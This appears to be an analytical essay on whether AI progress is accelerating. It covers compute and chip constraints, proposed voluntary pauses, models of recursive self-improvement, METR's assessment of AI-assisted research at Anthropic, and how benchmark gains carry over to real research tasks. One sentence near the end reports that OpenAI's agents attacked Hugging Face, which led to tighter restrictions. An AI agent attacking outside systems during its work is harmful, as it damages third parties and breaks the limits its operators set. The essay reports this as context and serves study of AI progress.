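New chips also take years to arrive in large numbers. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* predicts that companies will install most of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems, announced for 2027, only in 2029. Each system links many chips so that their combined memory can hold one very large model. Until a company has enough of these systems, it may be able to train a larger model than it can practically offer to all its users.

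If electricity demand for frontier AI grew 2.1-fold a year, it would rise about 40-fold in five years, and the largest training runs would need gigawatts, close to the average demand of a large city. Spreading a run over several data centres makes it easier to find the power. Epoch AI considers this feasible and estimates that AI will use only 1% to 2% of the world's electricity in 2030, although it names energy and chips among the most credible causes of a slowdown.

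A training cluster for 2030 would cost about $200 billion, so continued growth in compute depends on revenue. If revenue triples each year, companies spend a constant share of it on training, and compute gets 30% cheaper each year, as it used to, the training budget buys 4.3 times as much compute each year, which is close to the historical trend. But the price of renting chips rose by 30% in four months in early 2026, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. If prices instead rose by 30% every year, the budget would buy only 2.3 times as much compute each year. Faster revenue growth could compensate, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing about eightfold a year at that point.

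Good human-written text is becoming scarce. Epoch AI thinks public text can support a few more years of growth, after which images, video and model-generated data can make up the shortfall. Reinforcement learning needs less human text, but a shortage of tasks whose results can be reliably checked could hold it back.

The effect of a compute shortage depends on how fast methods are improving. The next table assumes that each year the index now gains 14 points while training compute grows 4.5-fold, and that efficiency keeps growing at the rate in the first column.

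| Efficiency growth per year | Points per year if compute grows 2.3-fold | Points per year if compute stops growing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| 6 times | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| 30 times | 12.1 | 9.7 |

If training compute could grow only as fast as the chip supply, the index would slow by between a seventh and a quarter. It would slow more if researchers also had too few chips for the experiments that lead to better methods. If RL came to need a lot of compute, or OpenAI finished catching up in pretraining, progress would only lose a source of acceleration, provided that other inputs took over. Progress would speed up further only if something made the inputs grow at an increasing rate, and the main candidate is AI's own contribution to research.

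### Pauses by choice

Developers could also decide to slow down. OpenAI proposes that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.732, models would reach that range in 2.5 to 4 months at the 2026 pace, or in about 1.5 to 2.5 years at the earlier pace.

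No such limit is in force yet. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Anthropic has called for the industry to pace frontier development, but it states in its stock-market filing that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

An agreement that limits pretraining but not RL and reasoning might not slow capability gains much. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to train base models to a lower log-perplexity than GPT-5.2's, OpenAI could still have made almost all of its 27-point gain on the Epoch index, because that gain came from RL and reasoning.

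## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research, at least at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because it uses AI in its own research. The estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence for it from the public version. A single doubling of the pace also doesn't mean that the pace will keep increasing.

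### How the loop works

Researchers at an AI company use their best model to write code, run experiments and analyse results. If the model helps, they find better training methods sooner, and the next model is better than it would otherwise have been. They then use that model for the next round of research. But researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more effort.

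Which effect wins depends on a single number. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build several models of the loop, and a simplified version of them is

dA/dt = k × A^φ.

A is algorithmic efficiency, and k covers inputs from outside the loop, such as human researchers and chips. The exponent φ is the strength of the feedback. When A is 1% higher, researchers add to it about φ% faster. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of k × A^(φ−1), so every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(φ−1). In the table, k stays constant and the first doubling takes 12 months.

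| φ | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 48 months | The loop fades |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 3 months | The loop strengthens |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 weeks | A hyperbola |

When φ is 1.5, infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. No real technology can do that, so φ would have to fall at some point.

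Cunningham and colleagues split φ into two parts. The first is the direct effect of known methods on the search for new ones, which is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The second is the effect through the models, because better methods make models more capable and more capable models find new methods faster. If the direct effect is 0.3 and the effect through the models is 0.5, φ is 0.8 and the loop fades. If models become more useful to researchers and the second effect rises to 0.9, φ is 1.2 and the loop strengthens.

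Progress can speed up even if φ is below 1. AI companies have kept raising k by hiring people and buying chips, which can hold growth steady even as ideas get harder to find. A tool that suddenly made every researcher twice as productive would double the pace at first, but the gain would then shrink if φ is below 1.

Doubling the pace of research doesn't double the Epoch index's growth either, because part of that growth comes from training compute. In the earlier example, compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency grows threefold and the index gains 14 points. If researchers made two years of progress in one, efficiency would grow ninefold, but the index would gain only 20 points, 1.4 times as many. To double the index's growth through better methods alone, researchers would have to work 3.4 times as fast.

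### Why one slow step limits the gain

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the original time that the faster part took and s is how many times faster it has become.

Suppose testing an idea takes a researcher 10 days: 1 day to think of it, 5 to write the code, 3 to wait for the experiment and 1 to interpret the result. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, it takes about 0.4 days instead of 5, but the other steps still take 5 days. The test now takes about 5.4 days, so the researcher is about 1.85 times as fast. Even if the coding were instant, the researcher would only be twice as fast, because the other steps would still take 5 days.

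| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part is 3 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 7.7 | 20 |

Once AI is very fast at one part of the research, making it faster there adds little, and extending it to the remaining parts adds much more. Increasing the share of the work that AI speeds up from 50% to 95% raises the maximum overall speedup from 2x to 20x.

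The law can underestimate the speedup because it assumes that people keep doing the same steps in the same order. When coding takes little time, researchers can test several ideas at once instead of waiting for each result. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). But running experiments at the same time requires more chips, so compute may become the next limit.

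The same kind of cap applies to the methods themselves. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose compute costs add up, so that

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If the efficiencies of two processes, A₁ and A₂, both start at 2, overall efficiency, A, is 1. Even if AI improved the second process without limit, A would never exceed 2, because the first process would account for nearly all the resources used. The researchers call this a "growth spurt". They expect spurts because AI helps more with some parts of model development than with others, and because some parts are already near their ceiling. For instance, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient.

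### What METR found at Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute by area, records of past efficiency gains, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 people. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it model access and free tokens.

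The main evidence that METR could publish is a chart of scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made about as much progress in that year as in the previous two. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the chart includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. METR dated unreleased models by when most employees could use them.

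Most of the METR team concluded from all the evidence, including evidence that isn't public, that Anthropic's overall pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though they would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3x or 3x. METR had previously thought a large speed-up unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute.

METR then looked for the cause of the speed-up in late 2025. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. According to the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, METR also considered a hiring spree, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the speed-up, but they don't explain why it lasted. The timing fits AI assistance, because around October 2025 Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

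METR's rough guess is that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If the pace doubled, on the simplest reading it would have risen by about 20% without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff said AI mostly assists people for now, although they saw early signs of it working more independently.

METR found no shortage of compute, data or ideas that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible shortages changed several times as it received more information.

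### How strong is the evidence?

The biggest weakness is that outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but METR says the public now has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

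The remaining chart is less precise than its interval suggests because, as Brinsa points out, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The choice of scale also matters. METR compared two long periods in which Anthropic's models were at different levels, so stretching the top of the scale would make recent progress look faster.

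The philosopher Toby Ord offers another reading, which Rodriguez calls the strongest objection she has seen. After allowing for a one-off jump from the much larger training run behind Claude Mythos, he estimates that the pace is only 1.4 times the old one. If the old pace was 12 points a year, a speed-up of 1.9 times would mean a gain of about 23 points in a year and a speed-up of 1.4 times would mean about 17, so a single jump of 6 points would explain the difference.

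The blogger Zvi was sceptical that progress jumped at Mythos and then returned to its old pace, but he considered that reading defensible based on the released models alone. The newest unreleased models count against it because they stayed on the steeper trend line, and METR thinks they make a lasting change more plausible. METR, unlike Ord, also saw Anthropic's compute figures. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. He may be right, but outsiders can't check this.

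Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when METR compares the company with other developers instead of with its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Public scores on the Epoch index fit the first explanation. Anthropic held the record in June 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and again in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, so Anthropic and the frontier both advanced 32.5 points over those two years. If Anthropic's pace rose 1.9-fold in October 2025, it gained about 12.5 points a year before then and 24 a year afterwards, while the frontier averaged about 16. Anthropic could therefore have nearly doubled its pace by June 2026 without the frontier accelerating.

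A company can gain on the frontier only until it takes the lead, so scores from after June 2026 are a better test. Globaia lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 points, 11.5 more than Claude Fable 5 had about five months earlier, which is well above the old pace. But that is one model, and its score comes from a different edition of the index.

All of this concerns one company and tasks that a program or another model can grade. METR doesn't know how far the speed-up extends to messier work, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that benchmark trends overstate progress there. METR also says its guess may be too low, because some growth rates have risen further recently and the index has sometimes understated practical effects. In mathematics, for example, growth in scores has not sped up much even though models have helped solve famous problems.

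### Is AI or extra compute responsible?

METR's finding rules out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but not in the compute researchers use to test ideas. The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that compute for testing ideas probably did grow faster. If AI lets researchers write up many more experiments, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy enough compute to run them.

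He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

where labour includes work by AI and compute is what the company uses for research. If labour becomes ten times as productive while compute stays the same, progress is 3.5 times as fast. If both rise tenfold, progress is ten times as fast.

Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than 50% of Anthropic's speed-up, compared with METR's 80%. As a rough calculation, if labour and compute rise in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. He doesn't dispute the speed-up itself. Rodriguez reports that he had earlier checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced.

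Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made more experiments worthwhile, AI arguably caused both parts of the speed-up. The distinction still matters for a forecast, because the feedback loop produces better models automatically, while chips cost money and take years to build. If half of the speed-up depends on buying more chips, it will be harder to repeat.

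Acceleration can also have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI attributes the 2024 speed-up to reasoning models, and METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

### What Anthropic says about its own pace

Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI lets it make two years of research progress in one year. The company's estimates of the speedup moved closer to that threshold during 2026.

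| Source | Estimated speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version of that report | 1.97 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's benchmark estimate, November | 1.9 |

The last three rows don't show the pace rising from month to month. The first is a lower limit, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than Haiku 5.5's because METR included newer, unreleased models.

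Anthropic was less certain in its private risk report than in its public one. It said privately that the acceleration might well have exceeded a factor of 2, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

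McCandlish wrote in November that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Rodriguez reports that Anthropic stated soon afterwards in its stock-market filing that it had crossed its threshold. Anthropic based this on its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

Anthropic also publishes an automation index, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September, the company reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figures depend on the accuracy of those ratings.

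Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast if people did the rest at their old speed, by Amdahl's law. A doubling would therefore have to come largely from AI helping people with the other 74%, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR.

Two measurements six months apart are also a weak basis for a forecast. Adding 25 percentage points every six months gives 51% in February 2027 and about 100% a year later. Multiplying the odds by the same factor as before, about 35, gives 92% in February 2027. Both calculations assume that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the first quarter of the work, but people probably hand over the easiest tasks first. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi, extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the company could be close to full automation by the end of that year.

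### Why people feel faster than progress is

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double their figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

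Even if the answers were exactly right and every researcher were 12 times as productive, the company's models might improve only about twice as fast. In Greenblatt's formula, making labour 12 times as productive with the same compute for experiments makes software progress 3.9 times as fast. Training compute still grows at its old pace, so the index in the earlier example rises only 2.2 times as fast.

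The answers are probably too high, however, partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Extra low-priority tasks can inflate measures of speed, so METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey of people's use of AI tools. An August 2025 Anthropic study of 132 engineers and researchers found that 27% of the work they did with Claude's help consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*.

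Suppose an engineer used to finish 50 tasks a month and now finishes 100, all with Claude's help. If 27 of the 100 are tasks she wouldn't have done before, she finishes 73 of her usual kind, which is 1.46 times as many as before, though she feels twice as productive. The extra tasks usually have some value, so her true gain is somewhere between 1.46 and 2 times.

People are also bad at judging how long work would have taken without AI. In an Anthropic system card, frequent users reported a median gain of 2x and a mean gain of more than 3x. A LessWrong commenter, wunan, doubts these figures because an earlier METR study found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the wording could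 have influenced the answers.

Measures of output don't depend on people's memory, but they can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculates from this that coding agents alone have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If models write longer programs for the same job, or more code that nobody needs, his estimate is too high. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

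### Can the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues used the data available in September 2026, two months before METR published its assessment, to estimate how much one extra point on the Epoch index raises the productivity of AI research. They estimate that each point has to add at least 15% for the loop between better models and faster research to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. Their rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is lower, at 9%.

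At 14 points a year, a 9% gain in research productivity per point compounds to a factor of 3.3 each year, and a 15% gain compounds to a factor of 7. The threshold is so high because each improvement has to offset the greater difficulty of the next one.

The calculation multiplies three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

- The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.
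- The percentage by which research effort rises when models become 1% more capable.
- The percentage by which models become more capable when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

All three are hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency grows from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year. If research effort grows threefold, the lowest estimate gives a return of 1 and the highest gives 2.1, because growth rates here are measured as logarithms. If the other two quantities stayed the same, a return 1.6 times as high as the one in their calculation would lower the threshold from 15% to 9%. The 9% figure relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which are probably too high.

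This conclusion could also change soon. Cunningham and colleagues say the 9% figure has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The growing independence that Anthropic's staff described to METR would raise it further. But there was no public figure for how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research, and attempts to measure how far researchers can substitute for experimental compute were inconclusive. If researchers are a poor substitute for compute, a shortage of chips would weaken the feedback loop however good the models became.

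METR's result is compatible with this one because METR measured how fast Anthropic was moving while it added staff and compute, whereas Cunningham and colleagues asked what would happen if those inputs stopped growing. The pace can double even if the loop is too weak to keep speeding up by itself. Rodriguez describes a future in which two years of progress take six months, then three months, then six weeks. This requires φ above 1 or outside inputs that grow faster and faster, and METR's chart can't establish either.

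More capable models also earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, creating a second, slower feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can help accelerate progress when the research loop is too weak to do so alone. The revenue loop is already under way at a single company, but it can move only as fast as manufacturers can build chips and data centres.

They also consider a feedback loop that strengthens only for narrow skills. AI research needs models that are good at writing and optimising programs, work that a computer can quickly check. If better methods mainly improve those skills, models could get better at AI research ever faster while their usefulness in the rest of the economy grew no faster than before.

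## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

Benchmark gains carry over only partly to real work. When OpenAI employees gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them in October 2026, up from 23% in March. By one estimate, the longest tasks agents complete reliably are still about 33 times shorter than benchmarks suggest. Much of that gap may come from differences in measurement, but the gap also seems to be growing. Models do worst at work that needs judgement, where no program can check the result.

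### OpenAI's record of its own research

These figures come from *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November update of a September report with the same main title. For the September report, an AI agent classified researchers' requests to coding agents as successes or failures. OpenAI left out requests with an uncertain outcome and grouped the rest by the estimated time a person would have needed, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks. OpenAI revised the method for November, so the two reports aren't fully comparable.

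| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 | Increase in the odds of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9 times |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6 times |

The November figures are for tasks the agents finished on their own. In September, OpenAI had reported that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. It also announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That announcement could be consistent with the November figures, because a system that sometimes completes a three-day task under human direction may still fail at most one-day tasks when it works alone.

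Success varies widely by type of work. In the next table, the figures for technical questions and for building environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the rest come from OpenAI.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
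| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The odds of success are 11 times as high in the top row as in the bottom row, while seven months of progress only tripled the odds. Some of the difference between rows may be due to task length, if monitoring tasks tend to be short. Success rates differ less between broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

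### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

Ramez Naam argues from these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what models can do. He puts the 80% time horizon in real use at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model.

He compares these figures with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled for about every five extra index points, so an index score can be converted into a horizon. The converted horizons are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as their real ones.

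Naam also argues that the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicted. If he is right on both points, forecasts that extend METR's trend to real research will be far too high, and the error will grow.

OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. But the size of Naam's gap depends on a benchmark figure of 9 hours, which is an extrapolation. The 80% horizon on METR's chart reached about 4 hours with Claude Mythos Preview, so 9 hours is more than one doubling beyond that. Benjamin Todd's similar conversion, using Anthropic's internal index, gives 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models.

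### Why the levels differ

Part of the gap may come from counting different people's working time. METR's contractors, who were new to each task, took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who knows the company's code, 16 minutes of that person's time corresponds to between 80 minutes and almost 5 hours of a contractor's time. That would shrink the gap from 33-fold to roughly 2- to 7-fold.

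Naam allows for this difference with a correction of up to a factor of ten, which still leaves a threefold gap at OpenAI. But OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human would take". If its classifier estimated the time an outsider would take, no correction is needed and the whole gap remains.

Real requests also include some that no one could complete, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool is broken. This matters a great deal at an 80% threshold. If a share u of requests is impossible, then

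measured success = (1 − u) × success on possible requests.

If 10% of requests are impossible (u = 10%), an agent has to complete 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, so its odds of success on those must be 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If its success curve is as steep as GPT-5's on METR's tasks, its measured 80% horizon would be less than half the true length, and its measured 50% horizon would be about a quarter shorter than the true length. If u is more than 20%, no agent could reach 80% at any task length.

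Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for impossible requests and tool errors. He describes only that figure as adjusted, so the adjustment may explain part of the difference between OpenAI and Google. Leaving out uncertain outcomes, as OpenAI did in September, could make agents look better than they are if they do badly on vague requests and the classifier often can't tell how those requests turned out.

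Real work is also harder than benchmark tasks in other ways. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences, including that benchmark tasks are scored automatically, don't require coordinating or competing with others, have few resource limits and rarely punish a mistake severely. A researcher's request may be harder in all of these ways at once.

A 33-fold gap between different kinds of tasks isn't unusual. METR's *Time horizon limitations* reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models perceive images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is only about 2 minutes.

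A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would delay progress without slowing it, as would a constant error in METR's human times. Closing a 33-fold gap takes five doublings, or 18 months at the recent benchmark pace. The tenfold correction for expertise reduces the gap to about 3.3-fold and the delay to about six months.

### Is the gap widening?

OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a rough check of the growth rate. The calculation below uses the same kind of logistic curve as METR's and represents the two task-length ranges by their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

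| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon in real use | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times | 5 months |
| 80% horizon in real use | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times | 19 months |
| Benchmark trend over the same period | – | – | 3.8 times | 3.6 months |

The gap between benchmarks and real use widened at both success rates, as Naam argues. But the length of real-use tasks that agents complete with 50% success still doubled about every five months, close to the pace on benchmarks. Growth at 80% was slow because success had improved more on long tasks than on shorter ones, which made the curve of success against task length flatter in October. This could happen if agents could now do some kinds of long task almost every time but still failed at other kinds, even short ones.

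The 80% figures are also much less reliable, because they extend a curve fitted to tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had completed 30% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the estimated 50% horizon would hardly change, rising to 144 minutes, but the 80% horizon would more than double, to 36 minutes. A worse result should not produce a longer horizon, and it does so here only because it makes the curve steeper. Naam's estimate is adjusted and probably draws on more than these two task lengths, so it is partly luck that both calculations give 16 minutes.

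His comparison from June to October covers only four months, enough for a little more than one doubling at the benchmark pace. New security restrictions at OpenAI may also have made some tasks harder to finish without help during that time. OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, then restored it with tighter restrictions. In August it moved work on GPT-6 Astra into more secure environments. Google's data cover a single period, so they can't show a trend.

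The mix of tasks also changed, and OpenAI warns that this could explain part of the rise in success. Researchers may have learned what agents are good at and delegated more of it. OpenAI's September report describes notable growth in requests for technical help and requests to monitor runs, the two kinds at which agents now succeed most often.

Suppose researchers gave agents only two kinds of task, monitoring, where they succeed 79% of the time, and serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If the share of monitoring tasks rose from 30% to 50%, overall success would rise from 41% to 52% without any improvement in the models. That share would have to rise by 43 percentage points to explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%. A change in the mix of tasks could therefore account for a sizeable part of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

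People may also give better models harder work, which would make progress look slower than it is. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports this shift among users of its programming tool, Codex. By May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users had asked for something that would take a person over 30 minutes, and 25.6% for something that would take over 8 hours, according to Virtualization Review (2026). A model estimated these times too, and the sample included only users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their requests.

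Grouping requests by length, as OpenAI does, removes the effect of longer tasks, but a three-hour request in October may still have been vaguer or harder than one in March. The data don't show which of these two biases is larger. A company could find out by saving a random sample of old requests and giving them to each new model.

METR explains that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. Models are therefore likely to improve faster on these tasks than on work that wasn't chosen this way. This alone could make the benchmark trend steeper than the trend in real use.

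### Tasks that need judgement

In November 2026, METR also tested models on research work with no simple right answer, and Kinniment and colleagues included these tests in the same update as the new time horizons. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's.

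Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at rating arguments. But METR placed recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That bar is probably lower than what METR's staff would need for their own work, since they found none of the designs useful.

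The argument test probably resembles one that METR (2026) gave Opus 5.5 before its release, which used a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated. A program can use such ratings to score a model's answers, which makes the test easier to run than the evaluation task, but the scores are valid only if the ratings are right. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. "Clearly below" and "borderline above" are two points on a scale without units, so they don't give a growth rate.

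*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a longer test of judgement by a team led from Princeton. The team took the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars for models and computing to investigate them. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and left more than half of their model budget unspent. When problems came up in automated reviews, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of trying another approach.

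Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the failures are informative because they have little to do with technical skill. A benchmark task comes with a goal and a way to tell whether the model has reached it, while the agents in this test had to decide for themselves whether an idea was worth another day of work.

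The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers criticised a similar weakness in agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers said Codex had helped produce key insights. This is some evidence that models are also getting better at choosing ideas, though it comes from interviews with a few people.

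### How much is a finished task worth?

The time people save by using an agent depends on how quickly they can check its work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and she spends five minutes writing the request. If the agent fails, she does the task herself.

| Time to check the result | Average human time at 23% success | Average human time at 46% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 159 minutes | 117 minutes |
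| 1 hour | 204 minutes | 162 minutes |

When checking takes 15 minutes, doubling the success rate raises the speedup from 13% to 54%. When checking takes an hour, the agent slows the work down at the March success rate and speeds it up by only 11% at the October rate. A steady rise in the success rate can therefore make little difference at first and then suddenly make an agent worth using, and this happens at different times for different kinds of work.

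Mistakes can get past a first check even in mathematics. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-generated manuscripts on 7 October, the day after it released them, because of a sign error. OpenAI revised fourteen others the same day.

Newer models save people a lot of time when a program can check the result. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, two models Anthropic released about four months apart. People using Fable 5 matched in 4.4 hours what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

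At the recent benchmark pace, task length grows about 2.2-fold in four months, so the gain for people in this trial was nearly as large. Random assignment makes this better evidence about the models than a comparison of different users would be. But it was a small trial of the method with a single task, and a script's running time is very easy to measure.

Other records show that people value agents highly, but don't establish how much more people achieve with them. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at the company's list prices, up 62% in a month. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model.

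Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company notes that its computing power also grew significantly, so agents can't explain the whole increase. More experiments help only if they lead to better models, and model progress has sped up much less. Agents' working time per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October, but iXBT reports that frontier models gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index after August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 since late 2024. Research done in October may not affect a released model for months, so this comparison could understate the effect.

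A task's economic value may not rise with its length either. METR notes that in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. If this holds more widely, forecasters can't convert longer time horizons directly into earnings.

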